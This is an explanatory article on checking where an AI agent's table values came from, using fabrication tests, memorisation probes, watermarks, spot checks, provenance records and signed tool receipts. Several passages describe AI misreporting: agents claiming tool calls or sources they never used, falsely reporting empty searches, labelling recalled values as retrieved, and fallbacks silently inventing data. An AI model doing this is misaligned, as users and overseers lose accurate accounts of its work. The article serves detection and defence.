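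Simulated values usually differ somewhat in distribution from real ones. Suppose the last digits of real visit counts are evenly spread, so 10% end in zero, while 40% of a model's invented counts do, with the other digits equally common. The distance between the two last-digit distributions is then 0.3. Flagging every count that ends in zero gives a true-positive rate of 40% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The difference between these rates equals that distance, but the test is useless for judging one cell.

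A group of cells is much more informative than a single cell. Flagging any group of 30 counts in which at least seven end in zero will catch about 98% of invented groups and wrongly flag about 3% of real ones. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) makes the same point about text: as long as two sources differ at all, the distance between collections of independent samples rises towards 1 as the collections grow.

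As with the detector of remembered values, false alarms matter most when the values a test looks for are rare. Schnell calculates that if a detector flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human-written ones, only about 16% of the flagged essays are AI-written when AI wrote 1% of all the essays. That share rises to 95% when AI wrote half of them. A flag on a column is therefore more likely to be correct if the user already knows that a download failed.

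### Looking for oddities in the values

The usual tests look for mistakes that a person or program tends to make when inventing data, or for links that don't support the value:

| Test | What it can catch in the library table | What defeats it or causes a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible values or combinations | A branch open 180 hours a week, when a week has 168 | A generator that discards impossible rows |
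| Repeated rows | One address and visit count under two names | Small changes to each copy; two workers may also have found the same real branch |
| Digit patterns | Too many counts ending in 000, or runs such as 12,345 | A random number generator; councils also round real counts |
| Missing extremes | No tiny village branch and no very busy central library | Telling the generator the real minimum and maximum |
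| Correlations | Visits that follow opening hours almost perfectly, or not at all | A generator that uses the real relationship |
| Dead links | An invented web address | An invented value linked to a real page; a real page may also have moved |
| Pages without the value | A link to a page that doesn't support the cell | A matching page that the model found afterwards; a page may also have changed since the model read it |

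No single test detects every kind of simulated data. If a script's fallback filled the visits column with 200 random numbers between 20,000 and 90,000, the last digits would look normal, but the column would have no values outside that range and almost no correlation with opening hours. If a model estimated the counts from the hours, the range might look reasonable, but many values would be round and the correlation would probably be too strong.

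Whether repeated values are suspicious depends on how likely they are to occur by chance. Many branches share the same weekly hours, so repeated hours mean little. Even 200 exact visit counts drawn uniformly at random from a range of 70,000 have about a 25% chance of including at least one match. A whole repeated row is much harder to explain by chance, as are the thousands of duplicates in the Kaggle patient data.

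Digit tests often use Benford's law, under which about 30% of values begin with 1 in many kinds of data spanning several orders of magnitude. The law doesn't suit weekly hours, because most branches open for between 20 and 60. *Enhancing Healthcare Integrity Using Simple Statistical Methods* applied it to dermatology payments and found departures in most of the variables, but treats the test as a preliminary screen. Real billing rules can also make some digits more common, so a departure is only a reason to look more closely.

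### Fake clinical data, from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, three Italian researchers, Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare, had GPT-4 invent a clinical trial comparing two kinds of corneal transplant. Wjst, who later worked with them, examined the file in a blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* He found seven flaws with what he calls a "quick & dirty" script:

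- no missing values
- nonsensical records of which eye was treated
- first names that didn't match the patients' sex
- a strange age distribution, with many patients aged exactly 17
- planned operations at weekends
- only five different values for visual acuity
- uneven second and third digits

The correlations looked suspicious to him but showed no major flaw. He considers a table with no missing values impossible in real life, but cleaning can remove gaps from real data too. The real hip-fracture records in a 2026 study had no gaps because the researchers had dropped 11,713 of 23,843 otherwise eligible records for being incomplete.

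In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (2025), Taloni, Coco and colleagues tested how easily someone could remove such flaws. They had GPT-4o invent 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies, and 103 of 304 forensic tests (33.9%) found signs of fabrication, including mismatched names, weekend visits, wrongly calculated ages and very weak correlations. They then built a custom version of the model with detailed instructions for avoiding these flaws. Its 12 datasets failed 14 of the 304 tests (4.6%), and four passed as authentic.

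That 4.6% is close to what genuine data might produce. If every test had the usual 5% false-positive rate, real datasets would fail about 15 out of 304. The comparison is rough, because some of the tests, such as comparing ages with dates of birth, should hardly ever fail on real data. But it shows why failing one test out of 25 is weak evidence against a table.

A generator can also avoid these flaws without anyone intending to deceive. *Anonymization and visualization of health data and biomarkers* describes synthetic patient records made to protect privacy. Some of the women in these records had prostate cancer, so the researchers added a rule that rejected such records. The rule made the data more realistic, but it also removed the impossible combinations that a test could have detected.

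Data can look plausible row by row and still lack extremes. In *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models*, the models wrote 40 plastic surgery scenarios without instructions about the patient's sex. Every patient was a woman between 25 and 65. No single profile was odd, so only someone looking at the whole set would notice.

Giving the model real summary figures removes many of these signs. *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* found that GPT-4o's invented surgical data closely matched a real dataset once the prompt included that dataset's statistics. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) gave three newer models the averages, spreads and ranges from 1,000 real hip-fracture records, but no correlations, and each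 model invented 1,000 patients.

Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the supplied averages almost exactly. The correlations were much less accurate:

| Source of the data | Amount of rehabilitation and length of stay | Days until rehabilitation and days until surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.84 | 0.42 |

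Claude's table had one correlation that was nearly absent and another that was far too strong. Its invented data was also too predictable, with a regression explaining 63% of the variation in patients' independence at discharge, compared with 26% in the real data. Checking correlations revealed far more than searching for impossible records, because only one record had rehabilitation beginning on or after the day of discharge.

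Each model generated only one table, so these results can't be used to rank the models. They suggest that relationships between columns are the best thing to check when each column seems fine on its own. The user needs data to compare them with, which for the library table could be published visit counts and opening hours from a similar group of branches.

### Programs, models and people as judges

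Researchers can train a detector to tell real rows from synthetic ones, using examples of both, instead of choosing tests by hand. Kindji, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Tabular Data Detection In the Wild*, did this with 14 public tables and four generators that had learned to imitate them. When the detectors had been trained on rows from the same tables, the best AUC (guessing scores 0.5) was 0.92 for the generator that was easiest to detect and 0.77 for all four mixed together. On tables they hadn't seen, the detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.60.

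*Robust Detection of Synthetic Tabular Data under Schema Variability* (2025) describes a later design by the same group that improved on this. Its best detector reached an AUC of 0.69 and an accuracy of 66% on unseen tables. Half of the rows were synthetic, so 66% accuracy means a gap of about 32 percentage points between the true-positive and false-positive rates. The library table would also be unseen. But none of the generators was a chatbot filling in facts, and the detectors read one row at a time, so they couldn't use repeated rows or correlations across the table.

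Landsborough, Rowe and Nguyen, in *Database Deception using Large Language Models*, studied fake records as a way to mislead hackers who steal databases. They asked eight small open models whether individual rows were real or AI-generated. They also asked 12 members of their own team. The real rows came from two sample databases, one listing musical artists and the other a grocery company's orders, and a small Llama model wrote the fake ones. These are the shares that some of the judges flagged as fake:

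| Judge | Fake artists flagged | Real artists flagged | Fake orders flagged | Real orders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 33% | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| LLaVA 13B | 46% | 40% | 41% | 35% |
| 12 people | 7% | 22% | 40% | 32% |

LLaVA flagged the most fake artists, but it flagged nearly as many real ones. No model's flagging rates for fake and real rows differed by more than six percentage points, which could easily be chance with 100 rows of each kind. The human judges did worse than guessing on artists. Many of the "fake" artists were real musicians whose names the model that generated the table had presumably recalled, so the judges had few invented names to find.

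When the researchers told the generating model to make the orders sillier, Phi-4 flagged 62% of them and the people flagged 84%. One order was for a company called Feeling Euphoric in a city called Towntown. The judges caught more because the fake rows were now further from the real ones, not because the judges had become more skilled. Newer models would probably do better, but they too are limited by how much the fake rows differ from the real ones.

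The records contain patterns that a judge could miss when reading one row at a time. In another test, the researchers added ten invented employees to a small database, and two of them were named Emily Chen. All seven of the invented phone numbers ended in four consecutive digits, such as 1234 or 4321. One of the four original numbers did too, so a digit test can produce a false alarm.

### Opening the links

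Links give the user evidence beyond the values. A program can open all 1,000 and report those that fail. This would have caught many errors in early chatbots' references. *Accuracy of Chatbots in Citing Journal Articles* found that 159 of the 162 articles GPT-3.5 cited and 53 of the 257 GPT-4 cited didn't exist.

The next step is to search each page for the value. If the cell contains 41,300 and the page contains "41.3 thousand", a simple search wrongly flags the cell. If 1962 appears on the council's page only as the year a swimming pool opened, the search passes a cell that the page doesn't support. So a person or a second model has to read the sentence containing the number.

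Checking each cell against its cited page is the most useful test of whether the evidence supports the value. It can't establish that the value came from that page, because the AI may have produced the value first and found a supporting page afterwards, which is called post-rationalization.

### Did the model memorise a published table?

Suppose an official spreadsheet lists the annual visits for all 200 libraries. If the user knows which model made their table and can run it without web access, they can test whether it could have recalled those counts.

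Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, developed four tests for this:

1. The header test shows the model the first rows of the file and asks for the next ones.
2. The row completion test does the same from a random place in the file.
3. The feature completion test hides one distinctive value in a row, such as an exact visit count, and asks the model to supply it.
4. The first token test asks only for the beginning of the next row and compares the model's accuracy with always guessing the most common beginning.

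If a model given no documents repeatedly produces exact counts such as 57,212, those counts must have been in its training data. A correct opening year is weaker evidence because it is fairly easy to guess.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed the header test on all six popular datasets that were freely available before 2021. GPT-4 could reproduce two of them in full, the iris and wine datasets. Bordt and colleagues found no evidence that the models had memorised five newer or less accessible datasets. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o reproduced the column names and some values of a public heart disease dataset.

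A failed test proves much less, since a model may have learned a table's contents without being able to reproduce them. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) found that six models reproduced nothing from Adult, a very common census dataset, on three of these tests, with 250 attempts at each. The researchers therefore used multiple-choice questions. One kind hides some values in a row and offers five ways to fill them in. The other offers five complete rows, only one of which is in the dataset.

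One study repeated its questions on altered copies of the data. In one copy, each column was shuffled separately, which keeps the typical values but destroys the real rows. If a model does well on the real rows but not on the altered ones, it has probably learned the rows themselves and not just the usual range of values. The study found evidence of prior exposure to four of the eight public datasets it tested.

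For the libraries, the user could write 50 questions, each asking the model to pick the real row from five, where the other four have altered visit counts. Random guessing would get about ten right, and would get 18 or more right less than 1% of the time. A score that high would therefore be good evidence that the model had some information about the spreadsheet. But it would show only that the model could have recalled the counts when making the table. Even researchers' probes of the model's internals don't settle whether it did.

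### Watermarks in generated tables

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer adds so that someone can later recognise generated data. *MUSE* (2025) explains one method, called WGTD, which works on the digits after the decimal point. Suppose a developer is simulating visits per opening hour for 200 libraries:

1. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal intervals and group neighbouring intervals into five pairs.
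2. They randomly choose one interval from each pair as "green" and keep the choices secret.
3. If a value's decimal part isn't in a green interval, they replace it with one from the nearest green interval. For example, 23.47 might become 23.52.
4. To check a table later, they count the green values.

With a watermark, all 200 values are green, compared with about 100 expected by chance (with a standard deviation of about 7), so the mark is unmistakable.

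The mark can survive a lot of editing. If someone replaces 150 of the values with unrelated numbers, about 75 of those will be green by chance, and the 50 unchanged values bring the total to about 125. A count that high would occur by chance in only about one in 4,000 unmarked tables. *Watermarking Continuous Tabular Data Generation* (2024) reports decent robustness when noise altered 75% of the values, even with a mark in only one column out of 100. But those tables had 5,000 rows. If someone also deletes all but 20 of the library rows, so few values remain that the expected count is only about one standard deviation above chance. *RaMark* (2026) finds that deleting rows weakens WGTD and similar methods for this reason.

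Rounding visits per hour to whole numbers is simpler and more destructive, because every decimal part becomes zero and this watermark disappears. Other methods can mark whole numbers. *Robust Spectral Watermark for Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) describes one that rounds such columns itself after adding the mark, with very small adjustments. Marking more columns makes its watermark easier to detect but changes the data more. MUSE embeds its mark in individual rows, so shuffling the rows doesn't remove it.

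Whoever generates the data must add the watermark, because one added later can't show where the values came from. The checker also needs secret information. In *Adaptive and Robust Watermark for Generative Tabular Data* (2024), the values in one column determine the green intervals for another. The checker needs the stored column pairs, intervals and random seeds, so a council analyst with only the file couldn't run the test.

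These methods also suit simulated data much better than a table of facts, because changing a retrieved year from 1962 to a green 1963 would make it wrong. A watermark can therefore identify a developer's invented libraries, but the lack of one doesn't show that a table is real.

### Checking 60 cells

The most direct test is to choose some cells at random and look them up. Suppose the user checks 60 of the 1,000 cells and finds no errors. If a share p of the cells is wrong, the chance of finding no errors is about (1 − p)^60. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%, so at 95% confidence, up to about 5% of the cells, or nearly 50, may still be wrong. One error in the sample would raise the limit to about 7.7%.

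Suppose 2% of the cells are wrong. If the user checks 60 cells, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.98^60, or about 70%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 149 checks. With links, at the one minute per cell assumed earlier, those checks take about two and a half hours instead of one. Without links, at three minutes per cell, they take nearly seven and a half hours.

Errors in these tables tend to cluster, so the choice of cells matters. Checking 12 complete rows also covers 60 cells and is more convenient. But if the 20 errors fill four whole rows, perhaps because the model confused those branches with others, 12 random rows have only about a 22% chance of including any of them.

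Sampling by batch can work much better than sampling cells at random. Suppose ten workers each handled 20 libraries, so the table has 50 batches, each containing one worker's values for one column. If one batch is entirely wrong, 60 randomly chosen cells have about a 70% chance of catching it, because a sample that size misses about 14 of the 50 batches. Checking one random cell from every batch takes only 50 checks and is certain to find the bad one. That leaves ten checks for the visits column, where estimates are most likely.

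If only half the cells in a batch are wrong, checking one cell has a 50% chance of finding an error. The file may not show which worker supplied which row, but the user can approximate the batches by taking each column in blocks of 20 consecutive rows, or by grouping the libraries by council or linked website. When a check finds an error, the next step is to check more of that batch.

### When a correct value reveals its origin

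A spot check measures accuracy, so 60 correct cells don't prove that the model retrieved any of them, since it could have recalled all 60. A good result may therefore not hold for next year's table, because a model that recalled this year's values may give the same ones after they have changed.

Recent changes are an exception, because they can help show whether the model recalled a figure or the system read it. If Marsh Street cut its hours from 38 to 34 after the model's training ended, the model can't have recalled the new figure. Several correct new figures would be good evidence that the system read recent text, though that text could have been a search snippet rather than the live page. If the table contains the old figures instead, the model may have recalled them or read an outdated copy.

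An unusual mistake can help in the same way. If the council's page is the only source that misprints the opening year as 1926, and the cell contains 1926, the value probably goes back to that page. But the model could have learned the misprint in training without ever opening the page, unless the misprint is newer than the training data.

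## Recording and proving where each value came from

Since a finished table rarely reveals where its values came from, the system has to record this while it builds the table. Each cell needs its own record, because a row can mix values from several pages. These are invented records for three cells in the Marsh Street row:

| Field | Opening year | Weekly hours | Annual visits |
|---|---|---|---|
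| Value | 1962 | 34 | Not found |
| Origin type | Retrieved | Inferred | None |
| Address | The library's history page | The council's timetable page | The three pages and two searches tried |
| Time of retrieval | 6 October, 14:02 | 6 October, 14:03 | 6 October, 14:05 to 14:09 |
| Supporting passage | "Marsh Street opened its doors in 1962" | "Mon–Fri 10–4, Sat 10–2" | None |
| Hash of the page | 7b1e…c209 | e40a…5d7f | One for each page |
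| Calculation | None | 5 × 6 + 4 | None |

A hash is a fixed-length string that a program calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters, and changing one digit on the page gives a completely different result. Someone with a saved copy of the timetable can calculate its hash and confirm that it is the page in the record. The saved copy is still needed because nobody can reconstruct the page from its hash. The live page's hash may also differ from the recorded one even if the timetable hasn't changed, for example because the page includes a clock or a rotating advertisement.

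The "not found" cell needs evidence too. Its record lists the searches and pages, which shows that the agent looked for the visitor count and saves the next person from repeating the work. If the model had recalled 1962 instead of taking it from a page, the record for that value would have a label but no address, passage or hash.

All this can go on a second sheet with one line per cell, which leaves the user's five columns as they were. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published PROV, a standard vocabulary for such records. Its three basic terms are entities, activities and agents. The timetable page and the value 34 are entities, the addition is an activity that used the page to generate the value, and the agents are the people, organisations or programs responsible. PROV also has a term for quotation, which fits the opening year. Using a standard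 lets other software follow a value through several steps, for example from the timetable to the slope in an analyst's report.

PROV provides a format but doesn't check what people put in it. The harness can fill in the address, time and hash from its own tool calls, but the origin type normally comes from the model, which makes it a source report. A model that recalled 1962 and then found the history page might label the year "retrieved", even though every other field in the record would be accurate. PROV can at least record whether the harness or the model wrote each part of a record.

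A developer can also have the model write only a page number and the position of the passage, and have the harness copy out the passage and add the page's address. The model then can't misquote the page or invent an address, though it can still pick a passage that doesn't support the value.

### The EU's rule on marking AI output

European law now requires a kind of provenance label, but it applies to the output as a whole. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the systems' output, in a machine-readable format, as artificially generated or manipulated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, although providers of systems already on the market have until 2 December, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm William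 Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*.

A table of numbers probably counts as text under this rule. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), another law firm's guide, notes that the European Commission's non-binding guidelines define text as characters or numbers that people can read for meaning. A voluntary code of practice then sets different technical requirements for different forms of text:

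| Form of the output | Marking under the code |
|---|---|
| A file such as a PDF, Word document or web page | Digitally signed metadata and a hidden watermark |
| Plain text of more than 200 tokens, such as a long answer in a chat | A hidden watermark |
| Text of under 200 tokens | None, because current methods can't watermark text this short |

A spreadsheet file seems to belong in the first row, and 1,000 cells pasted into a chat would belong in the second. In both cases, the watermark would have to leave the facts unchanged. A single cell copied into an email needs no watermark.

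The required mark shows only that the output is AI-generated, so a table of 1,000 retrieved values would get the same mark as a table of 1,000 simulated ones. The code encourages providers to add more detailed provenance metadata.

According to William Fry's account of the guidelines, the rule covers agents but not systems that merely reproduce existing content. An agent that adds up timetables and estimates visits does more than reproduce content. A provider might still argue that a copied value, such as an opening year, isn't AI-generated. Even if it won that argument for some of the cells, the law would not require it to show which ones.

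The article separately requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. The European Commission (2026) recommends in its guidelines that agents also identify themselves at key steps such as reporting, including when they rely on another AI system's output. The user of the library table would learn that AI workers had contributed, but not which values they had recalled.

### Receipts the model can't write

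A receipt is evidence of a tool call that doesn't depend on the model's account. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS in which the harness runs each call, signs a receipt and stores it before the model writes its answer. For the fetch of Marsh Street's timetable, the receipt would look something like this:

| Field | What it contains | What a checker can do with it |
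|---|---|---|
| `id` | A unique identifier | Find the call that the model cites |
| `tool_name` | `web_fetch` | See which tool ran |
| `input_hash` | A hash of the request, including the address | Confirm that a saved request is the one the harness sent |
| `output_hash` | A hash of the raw payload | Confirm that a saved payload is unchanged |
| `result_count` | 1 | Catch a wrong count or a false "nothing found" |
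| `facts` | Values that fixed software took from the payload, such as Saturday's hours | Compare them with the model's answer |
| `timestamp_ms` | The time of the call | Check when the call ran |
| `duration_ms` | How long the call took | Spot an implausibly fast or slow call |
| `signature` | A code calculated from other fields and a secret key | Detect a forged or altered receipt |

The signature uses a method called HMAC, which hashes a message together with a secret key:

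HMAC(key, message) = H(key₁ + H(key₂ + message))

Here H is the hash function, the plus signs mean joining text end to end, and key₁ and key₂ are two altered versions of the same key. Anyone with the key can check a signature by repeating the calculation, but it isn't practical to produce a matching signature without the key. The harness has the key and the model doesn't. If the model skips the fetch and writes 34 anyway, it can make up a receipt number, but the harness will have no receipt with that number.

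The paper's signature formula covers the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, but not the count or the extracted facts. Basu claims that changing the count would invalidate the signature, which isn't true of the formula as printed. Someone able to edit the stored receipts could change 3 results to 5, and a checker would notice only by checking a saved payload. Signing every field would fix this.

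NabaOS also has the model label each claim with one of six categories that Basu adapted from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy. Several match the origins of a cell's value. A direct tool output corresponds to a retrieved value, an inference to an inferred one, and an "ungrounded" claim to one that the model recalled or simulated. The software accepts another category, absence, only if the cited call returned no results. This check works for an email search but less well for Marsh Street's visitor count, because fetching a page that lacks the count still returns a result, the page itself.

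### How many errors the receipts caught

Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated responses in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained a planted error, with 200 of each kind:

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| A claim that a search found nothing when it had found something | 91.3% |
| A fact that differs from the tool's output | 89.1% |
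| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a direct result | 82.3% |
| A source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The paper reports that NabaOS detected 91% of the errors overall and wrongly flagged 4% of the correct responses. But each kind of error was equally common, so the overall detection rate should be the average of these six figures, 87%. Both rates are well above the 68% for the best alternative, a classifier that looks for suspicious features in the response.

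Planted errors are probably easier to catch than real ones, which Basu acknowledges may be subtler. The system also missed almost 6% of the calls that never happened, which is odd because it only has to look up a receipt. Perhaps it sometimes failed to identify which call the response referred to.

Claims that NabaOS marked "fully verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, and in most of the exceptions the tool itself had returned wrong data. Claims with no tool evidence were still correct 71.2% of the time. So if a cell in the library table has no receipt, the user should treat its origin as unknown but not assume the value is false.

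### Convincing someone outside

An HMAC signature works well for a developer checking their own model. It is much less useful to a company that buys the library table and wants to check the receipts itself, because checking them requires the secret key, and anyone with the key can write new receipts. The developer could have forged all of them before the sale, and the signatures would still be valid.

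Public-key signatures solve part of this problem. The signer keeps a private key, which creates signatures, and publishes a matching public key, which can only check them. The company can confirm that the developer signed a receipt but can't forge one. The developer also can't easily deny signing it, unless someone might have stolen the private key.

A dishonest developer can still sign a receipt for a call that never took place. The signature is stronger evidence if it comes from someone with no stake in the table, such as the cloud provider that ran the search. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor and control AI systems in use and finds a similar weakness. Most rely on technology already in commercial use, but they are ready only if the organisation running the system cooperates.

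The developer could also backdate receipts. To rule this out, they can build a Merkle tree by hashing each receipt, then hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. They give this final hash to an independent party on the day of the run. Any later change to a receipt will produce a different final hash. To prove that one of 1,000 receipts was in the tree, the developer only has to reveal that receipt and about ten hashes, so the other receipts can stay private.

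### Tying a value to its passage

A genuine receipt can be attached to the wrong value. Suppose the log shows that the harness fetched the timetable for Marsh Street library, and the cell for Elm Road library's hours cites it. The log correctly records the fetch, but the timetable doesn't support the value in the cell because it is for a different library.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, designed receipts that detect such swaps. Each receipt contains:

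- the exact position of a claim in the model's output, with a hash of its words
- the source document and the position, text and hash of the supporting passage
- a hash of everything the recorder logged during the run, in order, up to the answer
- the version of the source and whether the run had access to it

A further hash combines all of these, so it no longer matches if someone moves the receipt to another claim, run or version of the page.

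Hu and colleagues' check caught 1,275 of the 1,280 swaps they tried. When they moved evidence to a different claim, an ordinary citation with a separate log caught only 18% of the cases, while the combined receipt caught 99%. When they removed the part of the receipt that guards against a particular swap, the check caught at most about 6% of those swaps. In another test, with documents that changed, the system rejected 99.5% of outdated passages. This could help with Marsh Street's old figure of 38 hours, provided that the recorder has the newer timetable.

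Whether a passage supports the claim is a separate matter. Hu and colleagues' simplest rule accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the passage. "Marsh Street Library opened in 1926" would pass against a page that gives 1962, because five of the six words match. They wrote 16 claims to exploit this weakness, and the rule accepted all of them. A stricter rule that also looks for conflicting numbers and names accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims, down from 32.3%. At that rate, if 50 cells in the library table cited passages that didn't support them, about four would still be accepted.

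Like any fetch log, the receipt proves only that the passage was available before the model answered, not that the model used it.

### Gaps that need other evidence

Even a perfectly signed receipt depends on a trustworthy recorder and a reliable website. Different remedies deal with different parts of that problem:

| What the receipt leaves unproved | Remedy | What the remedy assumes |
|---|---|---|
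| The payload came from the named website | A proof based on the encrypted connection | The independent party isn't colluding with the developer |
| The public page had this text on that date | A copy in an independent archive | The archive and the agent received the same version |
| The cell follows from the payload | Reading the passage or repeating the calculation | The checker interprets the page correctly |
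| The website was right | A second source that didn't copy the first | The second source is more than another guess |

The encrypted connection lets the harness check the first point, but doesn't let it prove that point to an outsider. When the harness fetches the council's page over HTTPS, the website proves its identity, and the two sides then protect the data with keys that they share. As with HMAC, the harness has the keys, so it could have forged the page.

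Systems such as TLSNotary have an independent party hold part of the key while the connection is open, so the harness can't forge the website's reply. The harness can later reveal the timetable while hiding private parts of the exchange, such as a password. The website doesn't have to change anything, but the process takes extra computation and data, and only whoever connects to the website can use it. A developer who gets pages through a provider's search tool could at best prove what the provider sent. If the provider used a stored copy, there was no connection to the council's website during the task.

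A simpler method is for the agent to ask the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a public collection of saved web pages, to store the timetable, and then put the dated address in the cell's record. A reader who finds 34 hours on the live page and 38 in the table can then see whether the page has changed. However, the archive visits the page separately, so its copy may differ from the agent's and isn't evidence that the agent read the page. Some websites also don't allow archiving.

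When an agent's tool calls aren't visible to the harness, Basu suggests fetching every cited page again, repeating the calculations, checking that dates make sense and comparing important facts with other sources. This adds 200 to 500 milliseconds. It can also raise false doubts, because a second fetch may fail or return a page that has changed since the agent read it.

A signature cannot prove that the council's website is correct. If 1926 were a misprint on the site, it would still pass every check up to the last row of the table.

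### Having the model write a collector

The model can write instructions for collecting the data, and an ordinary program can then copy the values from the pages. Because the model never writes the values, this largely removes the problem of whether the model used the page.

In *Making Failure Safe* (Chen, 2026), the model fills in a structured configuration with web addresses, where the values appear on each page, and rules for cleaning up the text. A fixed program reads the configuration and collects the values. For the library table, the configuration might direct the program to the third column of a council's directory. If the Marsh Street row has 1962 in that column, the program copies 1962, even if the model would have generated a different value on its own.

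A form with fixed slots also leaves far less room than free code does for a fallback that fills a column with random numbers.

Chen compared the two approaches on 80 tasks whose sources people had checked. In one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the page and extracted the values on every run. In the other, the program followed a configuration that the model had written earlier:

| | Model extracts the values | Program follows a configuration |
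|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 81% | 50% |
| Average quality score | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Average tokens per run | 3,412 | 0 |
| Average time | 14.3 seconds | 5.1 seconds |

The zero excludes the tokens needed to write the configuration, but the developer can reuse one configuration for many runs. Half the tasks failed, which is a serious drawback for a one-off table. Many of those failures raised no runtime error, since the program finished without one in 80% of the tasks.

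The pass rates don't measure accuracy, either. A task passed if its quality score was at least 0.60. The score depends on whether the expected fields are present, filled in and relevant, whether attachments are valid, and whether the program ran without errors. It doesn't compare the values with correct ones, so a collector that always copied the hours of a neighboring facility might pass.

Writing a configuration from a plain description is also hard. On the full set of 138 tasks, 55% of the configurations passed, compared with 52% when the model could generate them freely. Chen then planted known faults in configurations for all 138 tasks, and automatic feedback raised the pass rate from under 1% to 100%. This shows that the repair process works when a valid correction is among the options. Chen does not claim that it can fix collectors in general.

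A collector would suit the libraries' weekly hours, since the developer may want to update them every month and a council's branches probably share one page layout. It would suit the opening years much less, because they may be in the middle of paragraphs on 200 differently written history pages, where a model has to read the sentence to find the year.

Anyone can run the collector again, but on the live web they will get whatever the pages contain that day, so they need saved copies of the original pages to reproduce the original values. Chen's system saves these copies during its small trial runs, which lets a checker tell a mistake on the website from a mistake in the extraction. To make the finished table reproducible, a developer would have to save them during the full run too.

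### Tracing calculations back to the data

A table may also include values calculated from copied ones, such as visits per opening hour. Marsh Street has 41,300 visits a year and is open 34 hours a week, so it gets about 23 visits per hour. A reader should be able to trace that figure back to both inputs.

*VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to leave such a trail when it analyses data files. As the model's code runs, software records which earlier values each new value depends on. The model must attach each finding to a value that exists in the program, or the software rejects the finding. To draw a conclusion from several findings, the model must list them and explain the step. A reader can then follow the resulting graph back from the conclusion to the original file. The software can't stop the model from describing a real value misleadingly.

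They measured the result with a grounding rate:

grounding rate = supported claims / all claims in the answers

One model splits each answer into claims, and a judge model decides whether the evidence the system exposes is enough to support each one. On this measure of grounding, VeriGraph scored 87.6%. The best of the other systems, an agent running GPT-5.4, scored 78.5% when the judge could use the full record of its work. The paper reports a 14-point lead for VeriGraph, but that is its lead over Claude 4.5 Opus, which did better than GPT-5.4 on the tasks and worse on grounding.

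A system can have a high grounding rate and still give poor answers. When Jin and colleagues left out the training on complete tasks, the rate rose to 95.0%, but the overall task score fell from 73.7 to 37.8. The rate covers only the claims a system makes, so a library table with ten well-sourced cells and 990 blanks would score 100%. Anyone reporting this rate for a table should also report how many cells the system filled.

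VeriGraph's trail also starts at the file. If a failed download left random numbers in the visits column, VeriGraph would trace the 23 visits per hour back to one of those numbers without showing that anything was wrong. The history before the file has to come from the records for the original cells.

### Cost, privacy and saved pages

Creating and checking receipts takes little computing time. NabaOS adds less than 15 milliseconds per response, and Hu and colleagues' system checks a saved run in about 1.3 milliseconds, although repeating the whole run takes 17 seconds. Storing the page text also takes little space. If the library table draws on 600 pages with 10 kilobytes of text each, the total is about 6 megabytes.

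Supporting passages help most by reducing the time people spend checking. If someone needs 15 seconds to compare a cell with the passage beside it, they can check 1,000 cells in a little over four hours. Opening every link, at a minute each, would take about 17 hours. They would still have to open some of the pages, because a short passage can leave out a heading such as "summer timetable".

Full records create a privacy risk, since search queries and saved pages can contain personal or confidential details. Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what the system stores, who can see it and how long it is kept. Amazon's CloudTrail log avoids this risk by leaving out queries and addresses, so it can't show where a cell's value came from.

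Replacing sensitive text with a hash may not protect it. An opening year, for example, has only a few hundred plausible values, so anyone can hash them all and see which one matches. The same method works on a hashed search for a person's name, given a list of likely names. Adding a long random string to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the string stays secret.

Saving pages also raises a copyright question. Copyright generally protects a page's wording but not the facts in it, so a table of opening years carries less legal risk than a folder of 600 copied pages. The law differs between countries, and a provider's terms can be stricter than the law. Amazon, for example, bans storing its search results in bulk.

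A developer could keep the short passages with the table, hold the full pages in restricted storage for as long as anyone is likely to dispute a value, and then delete the full pages. After that, a page's hash is useful only if someone else still has an identical copy. Archives often add code to saved pages, which changes the hash of the whole page. Storing a separate hash of each passage is therefore worthwhile, since the words "Mon–Fri 10–4, Sat 10–2" are more likely to survive unchanged.
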